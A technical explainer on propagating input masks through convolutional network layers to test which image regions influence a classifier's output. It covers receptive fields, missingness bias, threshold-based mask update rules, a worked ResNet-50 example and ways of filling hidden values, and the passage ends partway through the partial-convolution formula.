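# Propagating Input Masks Through the Layers of a Neural Network to Test Which Inputs Influence Its Output

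## Masks, receptive fields and what it means for a region to influence an output

Input masking tests which parts of its input a neural network uses. The tester hides a region of an image, runs the network again and compares the new output with the old one. The mask is an array with one entry per image position, 1 for visible positions and 0 for hidden ones. In a stricter form of the test, called mask propagation, the mask passes through the network along with the image, and the layers use it to discard or replace values that came from the hidden region.

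Two methods do this for convolutional neural networks, which process images with small sliding filters. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) presents layer masking, and *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) presents the method it is named after. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat the patches as a set, so the tester can simply delete the hidden patches.

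Masking is usually used for debugging. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. If we hide the owner, any change in the output should show how much the prediction depended on the owner's presence. That inference holds only if hiding the owner removes the owner and changes nothing else, which is surprisingly hard to do with images.

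### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, is a 224 × 224 × 3 array of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue intensity at every position. The three colours are the image's channels. The intermediate results inside a convolutional network are also arrays with a height, a width and channels, but their channels no longer stand for colours and may number in the hundreds. A "unit" below means one position in such an array, with all its channels.

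A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a 3 × 3 input with rows 0 1 2, 3 4 5 and 6 7 8, and a 2 × 2 kernel with rows 0 1 and 2 3. The top-left position gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19, and the other three give 25, 37 and 43. When the input has several channels, the kernel has a slice for each, and the results are summed. A layer usually has many kernels, one per output channel, and adds a learned constant (a bias) to each channel.

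The stride is the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. Padding is a border of extra values, normally zeros, added around the input so that the kernel can be centered on values at the edge. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the output width as (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1, where i is the input width, k is the kernel width, s is the stride and p is the number of padding zeros on each side. A 3 × 3 kernel with stride 1 and one ring of padding therefore keeps a 224-pixel width at 224.

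The remaining operations are simpler. Pooling also slides a window, but has no weights and outputs the maximum or average of the values in the window. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel. After training, the scale and shift are constants, so the operation is a fixed linear transform of each value, as *Batch Normalization* (2015) explains. Because of the shift, a zero input generally produces a nonzero output, which matters when zero is used to mean "nothing here". A residual connection adds a block's input x to its result F(x), giving y = F(x) + x. Global average pooling, near the end of the network, averages each channel over all positions, leaving one number per channel.

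ResNet-50, the network used in many of the masking experiments, combines all of these. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) describe its stages in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. The network reduces a 224 × 224 image to successive grids of 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 units a side. Global average pooling then averages over the 7 × 7 grid, and a last layer turns the averages into scores for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

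### The receptive field

A unit's receptive field is the set of input pixels that connect to it and so could change its value. For stacked layers, one can find it by working backwards. For example, a unit at the top of three 3 × 3 convolutions with stride 1 takes input from a 3 × 3 block of units in the layer below. Those nine units together take input from a 5 × 5 block one layer further down, and that block takes input from 7 × 7 pixels of the image. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used this reasoning to design their VGG networks, which stack small kernels where earlier designs had used large ones.

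Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general formula. With kernel widths k₁, k₂, k₃ and strides s₁, s₂, s₃, counted from the image upwards, the width of the field is

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

For the three convolutions, the receptive field's width is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. Strides make the field grow faster. Adding a 2 × 2 pooling layer with stride 2 between the second and third convolutions increases the width to 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 10. If a network has several paths, such as those created by residual connections, and the paths are aligned, the path with the widest receptive field determines the overall size.

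For ResNet-50, the same paper gives a receptive field 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Its figures for stride and padding also give the position of each field, and they show that even a corner unit of the final 7 × 7 grid has a field covering the whole image. Every pixel therefore connects to all 49 final units. Since every region connects to the classifier's output, asking whether a region connects is useful only in earlier layers, where many units still depend on a small patch.

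Pixels inside the field don't affect the unit equally either. In the three-layer stack, the numbers of separate routes to the unit from successive pixels along one dimension are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the centre pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove that in deep stacks, under simplifying assumptions about the weights, a pixel's effect falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The width of the area with an appreciable effect grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number.

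### Three meanings of influence

People who say that a region "influences" an output may have any of three things in mind, and the tests for them can disagree.

A region is connected to an output if some change to the region, however large, could alter the output. A pixel outside a unit's receptive field cannot affect the unit, whatever the image, but a pixel inside it may also have no effect, because the weights along the way may be zero or may cancel.

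The gradient shows whether a very small change in the region alters the output. It is the partial derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, and Luo and colleagues note that it generally depends on the image as well as on the weights.

Removal asks whether the output differs when the region is absent. The question about the dog and its owner is of this kind.

A function of two inputs is enough to separate them. Let f(a, b) = max(0, a − b), a subtraction followed by a ReLU, and consider the influence of b. There is a connection throughout. The other two answers depend on the values:

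| a, b | f(a, b) | Slope in b | f with b set to 0 | f with b set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a is 2 and b is 5, b alone keeps the output at zero, and setting b to 0 raises the output to 2. But the slope is zero, so someone relying on gradients would conclude that b is irrelevant. Trained classifiers show a similar effect, known as saturation. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise the same concern about mild corruption such as blurring or added noise, because a network may rely heavily on a region even if slightly disturbing that region has little effect on the output.

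When b is already 0 the disagreement runs the other way. The slope is −1, but setting b to 0 naturally changes nothing.

In the last column, 3 stands in for an absent b, which reverses the verdict on removal for both b = 5 and b = 0. Neither stand-in is correct, because the function takes two numbers and "no b" is not a number.

### Why a region of an image is hard to remove

A convolution has the same limitation as f. One can delete a word from a sentence and close the gap, but Jain and colleagues note that a convolutional network needs a contiguous image and cannot skip a "hole" in it. Testers therefore hide a region by replacing its pixels, and they have tried black, random colours, noise and blurred copies of the original.

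Black is a popular choice for masked regions because a zero contributes nothing to a weighted sum. But the layers of a network usually add biases too, so a region of zeros can still produce non-zero values. Black is also often not zero when it reaches the first layer. Simonyan and Zisserman, for instance, first subtract the average colour of the training images from every pixel, which makes black negative and the average colour zero.

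Filling a region with grey doesn't solve the problem, because the filled region still has a border. *Dive into Deep Learning* applies the kernel [1, −1], which subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour, to a white image with a black band down the middle. The output is 1 along one side of the band, −1 along the other, and 0 everywhere else. Blacking out part of a white wall adds the same two edges to the network's input, though neither is in the scene. A grey patch adds fainter ones.

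A more elaborate remedy is to use a generative model to fill in the hidden part with something plausible. Balasubramanian and Feizi object that if the hidden part was a dog's snout, the model will most likely generate another snout. The result may look natural, but it doesn't test how the classifier performs without a snout.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues use the term missingness bias for distortion caused by the way an input is hidden rather than by the loss of its content. In one example, they made three versions of a flatworm photograph by blacking out the patches that mattered most to the class, those that mattered least, or a random selection. ResNet-50 misclassified all three, as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". The crossword label came from the random selection. Scattered black squares do look like a crossword, so the label is a reasonable description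 of the mask and can't be used as evidence about the flatworm.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) measures the bias over a whole dataset by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean images. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of P′(c) log(P′(c)/P(c)), where P′(c) is the frequency of class c on masked images and P(c) is its frequency on clean ones. It is zero when the frequencies match. If a model's predictions split evenly between two classes on clean images and 90 to 10 on masked ones, the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). The measure can miss changes in individual predictions. If masking switched as many predictions from cat to dog as from dog to cat, the frequencies would stay the same and the divergence would be zero.

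A skew in the frequencies can also have a legitimate cause. Sridhar and colleagues' main example is a vision transformer that classifies brain scans as "tumor" or "healthy" and drifts towards "healthy" as more patches are blacked out. That answer is reasonable if the black patches cover the tumour. So they also tried leaving the central patches uncovered, where a tumour was most likely to be, and the drift persisted. In one scan, the black patches changed the prediction to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

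The choice of fill value can change the explanation as well as the prediction. Chanchal and colleagues look for a minimal sufficient pixel set, a smallest set of pixels that still yields the original classification when all the others are hidden. They ran the search on a photograph of an ibex with four different fill values and got four different sets. The network classified each set as an ibex, though none contained any part of the animal. This is a hand-picked image in a paper that proposes an alternative, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does show that whether a set of pixels is sufficient can depend on the fill value.

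### The two aims of masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi set two requirements for a masking method. Changing the hidden pixels should not change the output, and the output should depend only on the visible part of the image, not on the mask itself.

Painting over a region with a fixed colour makes the network's output fully independent of the region's original content. The painted image keeps the original value wherever the mask is 1 and has the fixed colour wherever the mask is 0. Two photographs with the same visible pixels are therefore identical after painting, so the network produces the same output for both. Blurring does not achieve this independence, because the blur is computed from the pixels it is meant to hide. Since painting is sufficient, independence from the hidden content is not a special advantage of methods that carry a mask through every layer.

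Painting over a region leaves the output dependent on the mask itself, and carrying the mask forward through the layers has to remove that dependence. Balasubramanian and Feizi split the effect of masking into three parts: the loss of the content, the colour that replaces it, and the shape of the hidden area. The tester wants to measure only the loss of content. The other two contaminate the measurement, and shape is harder to remove than colour, because a hole cut exactly around a pair of sunglasses has the outline of sunglasses whatever colour fills it.

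This aim cannot be met literally, because knowing which pixels are visible also means knowing which are hidden, so the outline of the hole can always be recovered. A workable version is that the hole should not act as evidence for any class. The extent to which this holds is a matter of degree and can be tested by experiment.

It also explains why applying the mask only at the input is not enough. A single 3 × 3 convolution mixes filler with real pixels along the border of the masked region, and after three such convolutions, one filler pixel reaches a 7 × 7 block of units. The resulting arrays do not record which values came from the image and which from the filler. Keeping them apart requires a new mask at every layer and a rule for computing it.

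## How a mask is updated from one layer to the next

A convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel computes each output unit from a window of nine input positions. The unit should remain unmasked if all nine positions are unmasked, since it then depends only on visible content, and should be masked if all nine are masked. A mixed unit is one whose window straddles an edge of the mask and so contains both masked and unmasked positions.

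A mask update rule computes a layer's output mask from its input mask. All the rules below keep units whose input windows are entirely visible and drop units whose windows are entirely hidden. They differ only in which mixed units they keep, meaning units whose windows are partly visible. At the first layer, the mixed units form a thin outline around the hidden region. This outline widens with depth, and halfway through ResNet-50 every unit may be mixed.

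### The threshold rule

Chanchal and colleagues give the rule in a general form. Average the mask over the unit's window, which gives the share of unmasked inputs, and keep the unit if this share exceeds a threshold τ:

m′[a, b] = 1 if (1/n) Σ m[k, l] > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here m is the input mask, m′ is the output mask, and the sum runs over the n positions in the window of unit (a, b). The paper's text calls the average a ratio of masked to unmasked features, but its formula gives the unmasked features as a fraction of all features. In code, this takes one extra convolution, with the same kernel size and stride as the layer's own convolution and every weight equal to 1/n, followed by a comparison with τ. The method then deactivates the units that fail this comparison by setting them to zero, so that later layers receive nothing from them. This step does not determine what values the remaining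 mixed units should have.

The mask update does not use the layer's weights. A visible position counts in full even if the kernel's weight there is zero, so the mask tracks which positions are connected to the layer's output, whether or not they affect it. The number of channels does not matter either, because the mask has one entry per position.

ReLU, batch normalisation and 1 × 1 convolutions have a window of a single position, so the share is either 0 or 1 and the rule copies the mask. The shift in batch normalisation can make the values at hidden positions nonzero, so an implementation has to clear them again before the next layer that mixes positions.

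τ is less finely adjustable than it looks. A 3 × 3 window has only ten possible shares, from 0/9 to 9/9, so all the values of τ from 0 up to 1 amount to nine different rules. At τ = 1 the rule would switch off every unit, even in a fully visible image, because no share exceeds 1.

### Growth, shrinkage and majority

At τ = 0, a unit is kept if at least one of its inputs is visible, because the average of their mask values is then above zero, and dropped otherwise. This is the same as max pooling the mask, which is how Balasubramanian and Feizi define the update for convolutional and pooling layers in layer masking. The kept area grows, and each 3 × 3 convolution removes a ring one unit wide from the hidden area.

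The opposite extreme keeps a unit only if every input in its window is visible. This is min pooling of the mask, and it shrinks the kept area. For a 3 × 3 window, any τ with 8/9 ≤ τ < 1 produces it.

With τ = 0.5, each output position is visible or masked according to the majority of positions in its window. A one-dimensional mask with a hole five positions wide illustrates all three behaviours. The kernel has width 3 and stride 1, and positions beyond the ends count as visible.

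| | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | Every input required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input mask | 11100000111 | 11100000111 | 11100000111 |
| After 1 layer | 11110001111 | 11100000111 | 11000000011 |
| After 2 layers | 11111011111 | 11100000111 | 10000000001 |
| After 3 layers | 11111111111 | 11100000111 | 00000000000 |

At τ = 0, a hole of five hidden cells shrinks to three, then one, then zero over three layers. When every input has to be visible, the hole grows to cover the whole row, also in three layers. Under majority voting, the hole stays at five cells. The last visible cell on each side has two visible cells in its window of three, so it stays visible, while the first hidden cell has only one and stays hidden.

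In two dimensions the majority rule also preserves straight edges, but not corners. A visible unit beside a straight edge has six visible positions out of nine in its window, and a hidden unit beside it has three. The corner unit of a hidden square has five visible positions and four hidden ones, so it becomes visible. The corner of a visible square likewise becomes hidden. A hidden square at least four units wide loses its four corners at the first layer and then stays unchanged. A 3 × 3 hidden square shrinks to a plus sign, then to a single unit, then to nothing. A 2 × 2 hidden square or an isolated hidden unit disappears at the first layer.

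The rule that one valid input is enough to make an output valid comes from earlier work on inpainting, the filling of holes in photographs. *Image Inpainting for Irregular Holes Using Partial Convolutions* (2018) introduces the partial convolution, which computes each output from the valid pixels alone and marks the output's position as valid if there was at least one such pixel. With enough layers, any mask with some valid pixels becomes all ones. This suits inpainting, where the network is supposed to fill the whole hole. In a test of influence, however, the mask can become all ones before the output layer, and it then no longer records which inputs were hidden.

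The same growth is a problem in work on sparse data. *Scalable Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which deals with particle-detector images that are mostly empty, reports that in d dimensions one active site becomes 3^d sites after one convolution and 5^d after two. In a two-dimensional image, that is 9 sites and then 25. *3D Semantic Segmentation with Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks* (2017) stops the spread by computing outputs only at sites that were already active. Applied to masks, this means that each updated mask value depends only on the centre of the window. No value of τ gives this rule, because the threshold rule treats all positions in the window alike.

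*Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* (2023) applies sparse convolution to ordinary photographs, to train a network by hiding parts of an image and having it reconstruct them. It uses sparse convolution because the mask pattern vanishes after several ordinary convolutions, whereas sparse convolution keeps the same share of the image hidden at every layer. A drawback, noted in the 2017 paper, is that the network processes two visible pieces separately if there is a gap between them. Information passes between them only after strided or pooling layers have brought them close enough to share a window.

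Balasubramanian and Feizi considered a strict rule that keeps a unit only if no hidden content reaches it, but rejected it because the visible portion "can quickly vanish to zero". How quickly this happens depends on the network, and the calculation for ResNet-50 is given below.

### Thresholds applied layer by layer

With τ = 0.5, a unit in the first layer stays active when more than half of its receptive field is visible, but this rule does not generally hold for units in the second layer or deeper.

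With two layers of kernel width 3, the final unit has a receptive field of five pixels. If the input mask is 11001, with 1 marking a visible pixel, the three windows in the first layer are 110, 100 and 001, and their majorities are 1, 0 and 0. The majority of 100 is 0, so the final unit is off, although three of the five pixels are visible. If the mask is 00110, the windows are 001, 011 and 110, their majorities are 0, 1 and 1, and the final unit stays on with only two of the five pixels visible.

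This is partly because central pixels have more routes to the final unit. The five pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes, nine in total. Visible pixels account for four of these routes in the mask 11001 and five in 00110. For all 32 possible masks, two layers of majority voting give the same result as a single majority vote in which each pixel is weighted by its number of routes.

That no longer holds with a third layer, because each threshold discards the size of the majority. Two adjacent visible pixels in an otherwise hidden row each have two visible positions in their three-position window, so both stay visible at every layer. After ten layers, a unit has a receptive field of 21 pixels, and two visible pixels at its centre are enough to keep it active. Conversely, if those two are the only hidden pixels, the unit is inactive even though the other 19 are visible. In two dimensions, a 4 ×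 4 block without its corners is stable in the same way, so 12 visible positions can keep a unit active at any depth.

This problem does not arise at the extremes, because a maximum of maxima is the maximum over the whole receptive field, and likewise for minima. In a plain stack of layers, a unit that is off at τ = 0 therefore has no visible pixels in its receptive field, and a unit that is on under the strict rule has no hidden ones. For any τ that gives different results from both, the final mask is harder to interpret because it depends on where the visible pixels are as well as how many there are.

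### Strides, pooling and the image border

A strided layer needs a smaller mask, which the rule produces if it uses the layer's own stride. With kernel width 3, stride 2 and one padding cell at each end, the mask 11100000111 becomes 110011 at both τ = 0 and τ = 0.5. If the hole is one cell further right, as in 11110000011, the output is 111011 at τ = 0, with a hole of one cell, and 110001 at τ = 0.5, with a hole of three. The width of the output hole can therefore depend on how the original hole lines up with the stride, as well as on τ.

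Max and average pooling follow the same rule with their own windows. When a window has an even number of positions, τ = 0.5 can produce ties. If two positions in a 2 × 2 window are visible, the visible share is exactly 0.5, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the unit is masked.

Global average pooling is the last step to use the mask, because no positions remain after it. Balasubramanian and Feizi divide the average over all positions by the fraction of positions kept to get the average over the kept ones.

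The mask update must specify whether the zeros padded around an image count as visible or hidden. The 2018 inpainting paper treats everything beyond the border as another hole, and *Partial Convolution based Padding* (2018) turns this into a general method for handling image borders. When one valid input is enough to keep a unit on, counting the padding as hidden switches off no units in an unmasked image, because every window centred on an image position contains at least that position. At τ = 0.5, however, the corner units switch off even when no input is masked. A 3 × 3 window centred on a corner has four positions inside the image and five outside, so its visible share is only 4/9.

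Chanchal and colleagues allow padding to count as either visible or masked. With τ = 0.5, it should count as visible so that a fully visible image gives the network's original output.

### Where two branches meet

So far each layer has had one input mask. Many networks also join branches, and the branches may arrive with different masks.

Concatenation stacks the channels of one branch on those of another. The inpainting network uses it repeatedly to feed copies of early layers into late ones. The network stores a separate mask for each channel and concatenates the masks along with the values. A position can therefore be visible in some channels and hidden in others, which would be impossible with one mask entry per position. The final layer also receives the original image and mask, so a hole that closed in an earlier layer of the deep branch is present again in part of the final layer's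 input.

Residual addition is harder because the sum has only one value per channel, so the two branches' masks must be combined into one. If a position is visible in one branch and hidden in the other, the sum there contains visible content but lacks a term that the network had during training. Keeping positions that are visible in either branch preserves all the visible content, while keeping only those visible in both discards incomplete sums.

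Balasubramanian and Feizi multiply the two branches' masks, so layer masking keeps a position only if it is unmasked in both branches. This doesn't match their rule for convolutions. If we treat the two branches as a window with two inputs, the share of unmasked inputs can be 0, 1/2 or 1. One unmasked branch would be enough at τ = 0, the threshold that corresponds to max pooling, but multiplying the masks corresponds to a τ of 0.5 or more.

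Chanchal and colleagues are vaguer about additions from outside the main path. Their proof applies "the same combination function" to the masks as to the values. Taken literally, this would mean adding the masks in a residual sum, and at τ = 0 a position kept in either branch would survive. But they seem to have padding in mind more than residual branches when they discuss additions, and their algorithm carries a single mask from layer to layer.

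The choice has large consequences in a residual network. In an ordinary block, the shortcut carries the input x and its mask m forward unchanged, while the other branch applies the convolutions and produces a mask m′. At τ = 0, m′ keeps everything that m keeps, because each window includes its own centre, and it also keeps a ring around that region. Layer masking's rule for addition then multiplies m′ by m, which removes the ring that its rule for convolutions added and leaves m.

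Balasubramanian and Feizi acknowledge that multiplying the masks loses some information, but call the loss negligible in practice. In an ordinary block, the multiplication removes the whole ring. In ResNet-50, the main branch of each block consists of a 1 × 1, a 3 × 3 and another 1 × 1 convolution. The ring's values first appear in the output of the 3 × 3 convolution, and the 1 × 1 convolution that follows does not mix positions, so they affect no other unit before the addition removes them. The mixed units on the visible side of the edge remain.

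So in the residual blocks of ResNet-50, layer masking produces the same mask as the submanifold rule, which keeps an output position exactly when the input position at the centre of its window is kept. Smaller ResNets such as ResNet-34 have two 3 × 3 convolutions per block, so values from the first ring can reach kept units through the second convolution, though the mask after the addition is again m.

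### A hidden square in ResNet-50

This example applies these rules to a whole network, with the central 112 × 112 pixels of a 224 × 224 image hidden, a quarter of its area. The layer settings come from *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, part of PyTorch's library of image models. Everything that follows is derived from those settings, not measured.

With pixels numbered from 0, the hidden rows and columns run from 56 to 167. A window is fully hidden when both its rows and its columns lie in this range, so following one dimension is enough. The calculation starts at τ = 0 and keeps a sum if either branch is kept.

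The first convolution has kernel width 7, stride 2 and padding 3, so its unit j covers pixels 2j − 3 to 2j + 3. All of these pixels are hidden for j from 30 to 82, so 53 of the 112 units are hidden. The next layer is max pooling with kernel width 3, stride 2 and padding 1. Its unit j covers convolution units 2j − 1 to 2j + 1, so units 16 to 40 are hidden, or 25 out of 56.

Four stages of residual blocks follow (conv2_x to conv5_x in He et al.), with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block has one 3 × 3 convolution, which takes one unit off each side of the hole. The three blocks of conv2_x reduce the hole's width to 23, 21 and then 19 units, so it now covers units 19 to 37.

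The first block of conv3_x has stride 2. Its 3 × 3 convolution covers only hidden inputs for units 10 to 18, and the shortcut, a 1 × 1 convolution with the same stride, gives the same range. The hole is now 9 of 28 units wide. The remaining blocks narrow it to 7, 5 and then 3 units, leaving units 13 to 15 hidden. In the first block of conv4_x, only unit 7 stays hidden, because it covers exactly those three units. It has visible neighbours in the second block, so the hole disappears there.

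Under layer masking's rule for addition, the width of the hidden region changes only at strided layers. After the max pooling layer, units 16 to 40 are hidden. They stay hidden throughout conv2_x because every block returns the mask it received. At the start of each later stage, the shortcut takes every second unit, so the hidden units become 8 to 20, then 4 to 10, and finally 2 to 5. The strided 3 × 3 convolution in the other branch hides fewer units each time, so it doesn't affect the combined mask.

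The table gives the width of the hidden square after each step. The last column applies the strict rule at every step in both branches. This rule keeps a unit only if all of its inputs are visible, counting padding as visible.

| After | Grid width | Either branch is enough (τ = 0) | Both branches needed (layer masking) | Every input needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 224 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
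| 7 × 7 convolution | 112 | 53 | 53 | 59 |
| Max pooling | 56 | 25 | 25 | 31 |
| conv2_x, blocks 1 to 3 | 56 | 23, 21, 19 | 25 | 33, 35, 37 |
| conv3_x, blocks 1 to 4 | 28 | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 13 | 19, 21, 23, 25 |
| conv4_x, block 1 | 14 | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| conv4_x, block 2 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| conv5_x | 7 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The receptive-field formula confirms that the hole closes at the second block of conv4_x. After the first block, a unit's field is 107 pixels wide, which fits inside the 112-pixel-wide hidden square. For unit 7, it runs from pixel 59 to pixel 165. After the second block, the field is 139 pixels wide, too wide to fit.

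The position of the stride within a block makes a small difference. The original design puts it in the first 1 × 1 convolution, whereas PyTorch puts it in the 3 × 3 convolution. In the original design, the hole closes one block earlier, in the first block of conv4_x, and layer masking's result is unchanged. The width of 483 pixels given earlier for ResNet-50's full receptive field is also for the original design. In PyTorch's version the width is 427 pixels, and the receptive field of the top-left unit in the final grid stops ten pixels short of the image's right and bottom edges.

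Layer masking thus ends with a 4 × 4 block of the final 7 × 7 units hidden. The block covers 33 per cent of the grid, whereas the original square covered a quarter of the image. It is slightly off centre, with two visible rows above it and one below. Under the rule that a unit is visible if either branch is visible, all 49 units count as visible, so the square no longer appears in the final mask.

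One can also trace layer masking's final mask backwards. Unit j of the last grid is hidden exactly when unit 8j after the max pooling layer is hidden, and that earlier unit has a receptive field only 11 pixels wide. So 49 small patches, each 11 × 11 pixels and spaced 32 pixels apart, determine the whole final mask, whatever happens between them. (At the image's border, part of the patch lies outside.)

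Small hidden regions can therefore disappear from the mask. Many masking experiments divide the image into 16 × 16 patches. If a single patch away from the border is hidden, exactly one unit is hidden after the max pooling layer. One unit remains hidden through conv3_x, but the stride at the start of conv4_x skips it, so layer masking treats the image as fully visible from there on.

A majority rule would preserve the large square better than max pooling does. Under this rule, in a one-dimensional version of the network, a hidden stretch of 112 out of 224 pixels is 56 wide after the first layer and 28 after the second, then 28, 14, 7 and 4 wide at the ends of the four stages. The rule for additions makes no difference here, because both branches of every block have the same mask. In two dimensions, the square's corners would also erode.

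The last column of the table shows how quickly the visible region shrinks under the strict rule. With three quarters of the image visible, no units count as visible after the second block of conv4_x, the same block in which the hole closes under the most lenient rule. From that block on, every unit is therefore mixed, with both hidden and visible pixels in its receptive field, and whether it counts as visible depends entirely on how the chosen rule has treated mixed units up to that point. Mixed units make up 5 per cent of the total after the first convolution, 32 per cent at the end of conv2_x and 79 per cent at the end of conv3_x.

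## What replaces the hidden values at the edge of a mask

A 3 × 3 convolution at the edge of a hole needs nine values, and only some of them come from the visible image. Any rule that keeps mixed units must either fill in the missing values or correct for their absence. This choice affects much of the network, because most units in the deeper layers are mixed in the ResNet-50 example.

### Zeros

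The simplest option is to multiply a layer's values by the mask, which sets every hidden value to zero. However, this can create false edges. For example, the Prewitt filter, a 3 × 3 kernel whose rows are all −1 0 1, detects vertical edges by subtracting the sum of the left column of its window from the sum of the right column. On a flat patch where every value is 6, it gives 18 − 18 = 0. If the left column is hidden and set to zero, it gives 18, as it would at a real edge between 0 and 6.

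Balasubramanian and Feizi hid a central square of an image and filled it with zeros at every layer of ResNet-50. The activations after the first residual block had a bright line along the top of the square. They hypothesize that the jump from image to zeros triggers edge-sensitive filters.

They did not test individual filters, but research on padding supports the idea, because the ring of zeros around an image creates the same kind of jump. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) looked for filters in ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and GoogLeNet that respond distinctively at the image border. They compared each filter's outputs along the border with its outputs elsewhere, and then with only the most extreme of those, to rule out ordinary edge detectors. About 2 per cent of the filters passed both tests, including 81 in ResNet-50. In the examples they examined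 closely, the border response disappeared when they replaced the zeros with a mirror image of the values inside the border. Another filter responded most distinctively on the second row from the top, where its window contains no padding, so the information about the border must have come from an earlier layer. A hole full of zeros in the middle of a picture could plausibly set off such filters, and later layers would then receive a signal that normally marks the picture's border.

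Zero is not a neutral value inside a network either. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) gave a traffic-light detector an image of all zeros. The first layer's zero padding matched the image, so its output was uniform. The layer's biases made that output nonzero, however, so the zero padding at the next layer created an edge around it. The distortion grew thicker with depth and eventually spread inwards. In a real scene, the detector gave a clearly visible traffic light in the distorted band a score of only 7 per cent, but a high score when the image was shifted up or down.

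Batch normalisation can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a kernel averages its nine inputs, and its output is normally about 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Setting three inputs to zero lowers the output to about 4. After normalisation, that is about four standard deviations below the mean, a value the later layers would rarely have received in training.

### Switching a unit off is also a choice of value

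Chanchal and colleagues present Activation-Deactivation as a way to avoid masking values. Their algorithm for convolutional networks, ConvAD, multiplies the values by the mask at chosen points in the network and doesn't fill in the edges. They acknowledge "leakage" through mixed units. But a deactivated unit still passes zero to the next layer. After a ReLU, a unit also outputs zero when its feature is absent, so the next layer can't distinguish a hidden patch of fur from a visible patch without fur.

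Researchers who switch off parts of language models have the same problem. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two effects of replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of the information the output carried, and it is the only effect a test of importance should measure. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that never arose in training.

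Li and Janson estimated the share of each in GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For each component, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage to the model's predictions. For the median component, this constant did 11 per cent of the damage that zero did and 33 per cent of the damage that the component's mean output did. None of these constants carries information about the particular sentence, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing. On that reasoning, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing came from the zero itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zeros in its main experiments, but calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats the experiments with means.

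Image networks may be more tolerant of zeros. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) replaced the values in growing numbers of feature maps (whole channels) with either zeros or the maps' means, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Zeros did significantly less damage. One possible reason is that a ReLU outputs zero very often, whereas holding a channel at its mean everywhere is like adding a faint feature across the whole image. So zero isn't always the worst choice, but its effect still has to be measured.

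### Neighbour padding

Layer masking fills the hidden side of the edge with values taken from the visible side. Balasubramanian and Feizi call this neighbour padding. Before each convolution or pooling layer with a kernel of width k, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set all hidden values to zero.
2. For every position, add up the values in the surrounding 3 × 3 block, and count the block's unmasked positions.
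3. At each masked position with at least one unmasked neighbour, write the sum divided by the count.
4. Mark these positions as unmasked for the purposes of filling.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been k rounds.

Here is the bottom right corner of a layer with four hidden positions:

| Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 8 6 | 4 8 6 | 4 8 6 |
| 2 ? ? | 2 4 7 | 2 4 7 |
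| 0 ? ? | 0 1 ? | 0 1 4 |

In the first round, the central position has five visible neighbours, which average (4 + 8 + 6 + 2 + 0)/5 = 4. The positions to its right and below it have two each, which average (8 + 6)/2 = 7 and (2 + 0)/2 = 1 respectively. The corner has no visible neighbours until the second round, when it receives (4 + 7 + 1)/3 = 4. The paper's text describes averaging the "non-zero neighbors", but its pseudocode counts unmasked ones, so the averages here include the visible 0. The difference matters after a ReLU, when many visible values are zero.

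One fewer round of filling, k − 1, would be enough, because a kept unit has at least one visible position in its window and every other position in the window is at most k − 1 steps from it. The filled values depend only on visible ones, so they contain no information from the hidden content. They are also temporary. The mask update determines which outputs are kept, and the next layer clears its own hidden positions and fills them again from its own values. A deep layer therefore extends the features computed next to the hidden region, whereas painting the image would extend a colour.

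### Partial convolution

Instead of guessing the missing inputs, a layer can leave them out and scale up the rest. This is the arithmetic of the partial convolution, whose mask update rule appeared above. *Image Inpainting for Irregular Holes Using Partial Convolutions* defines the output as

x′ = (sum of weight × value over the visible positions) × k²/s + b

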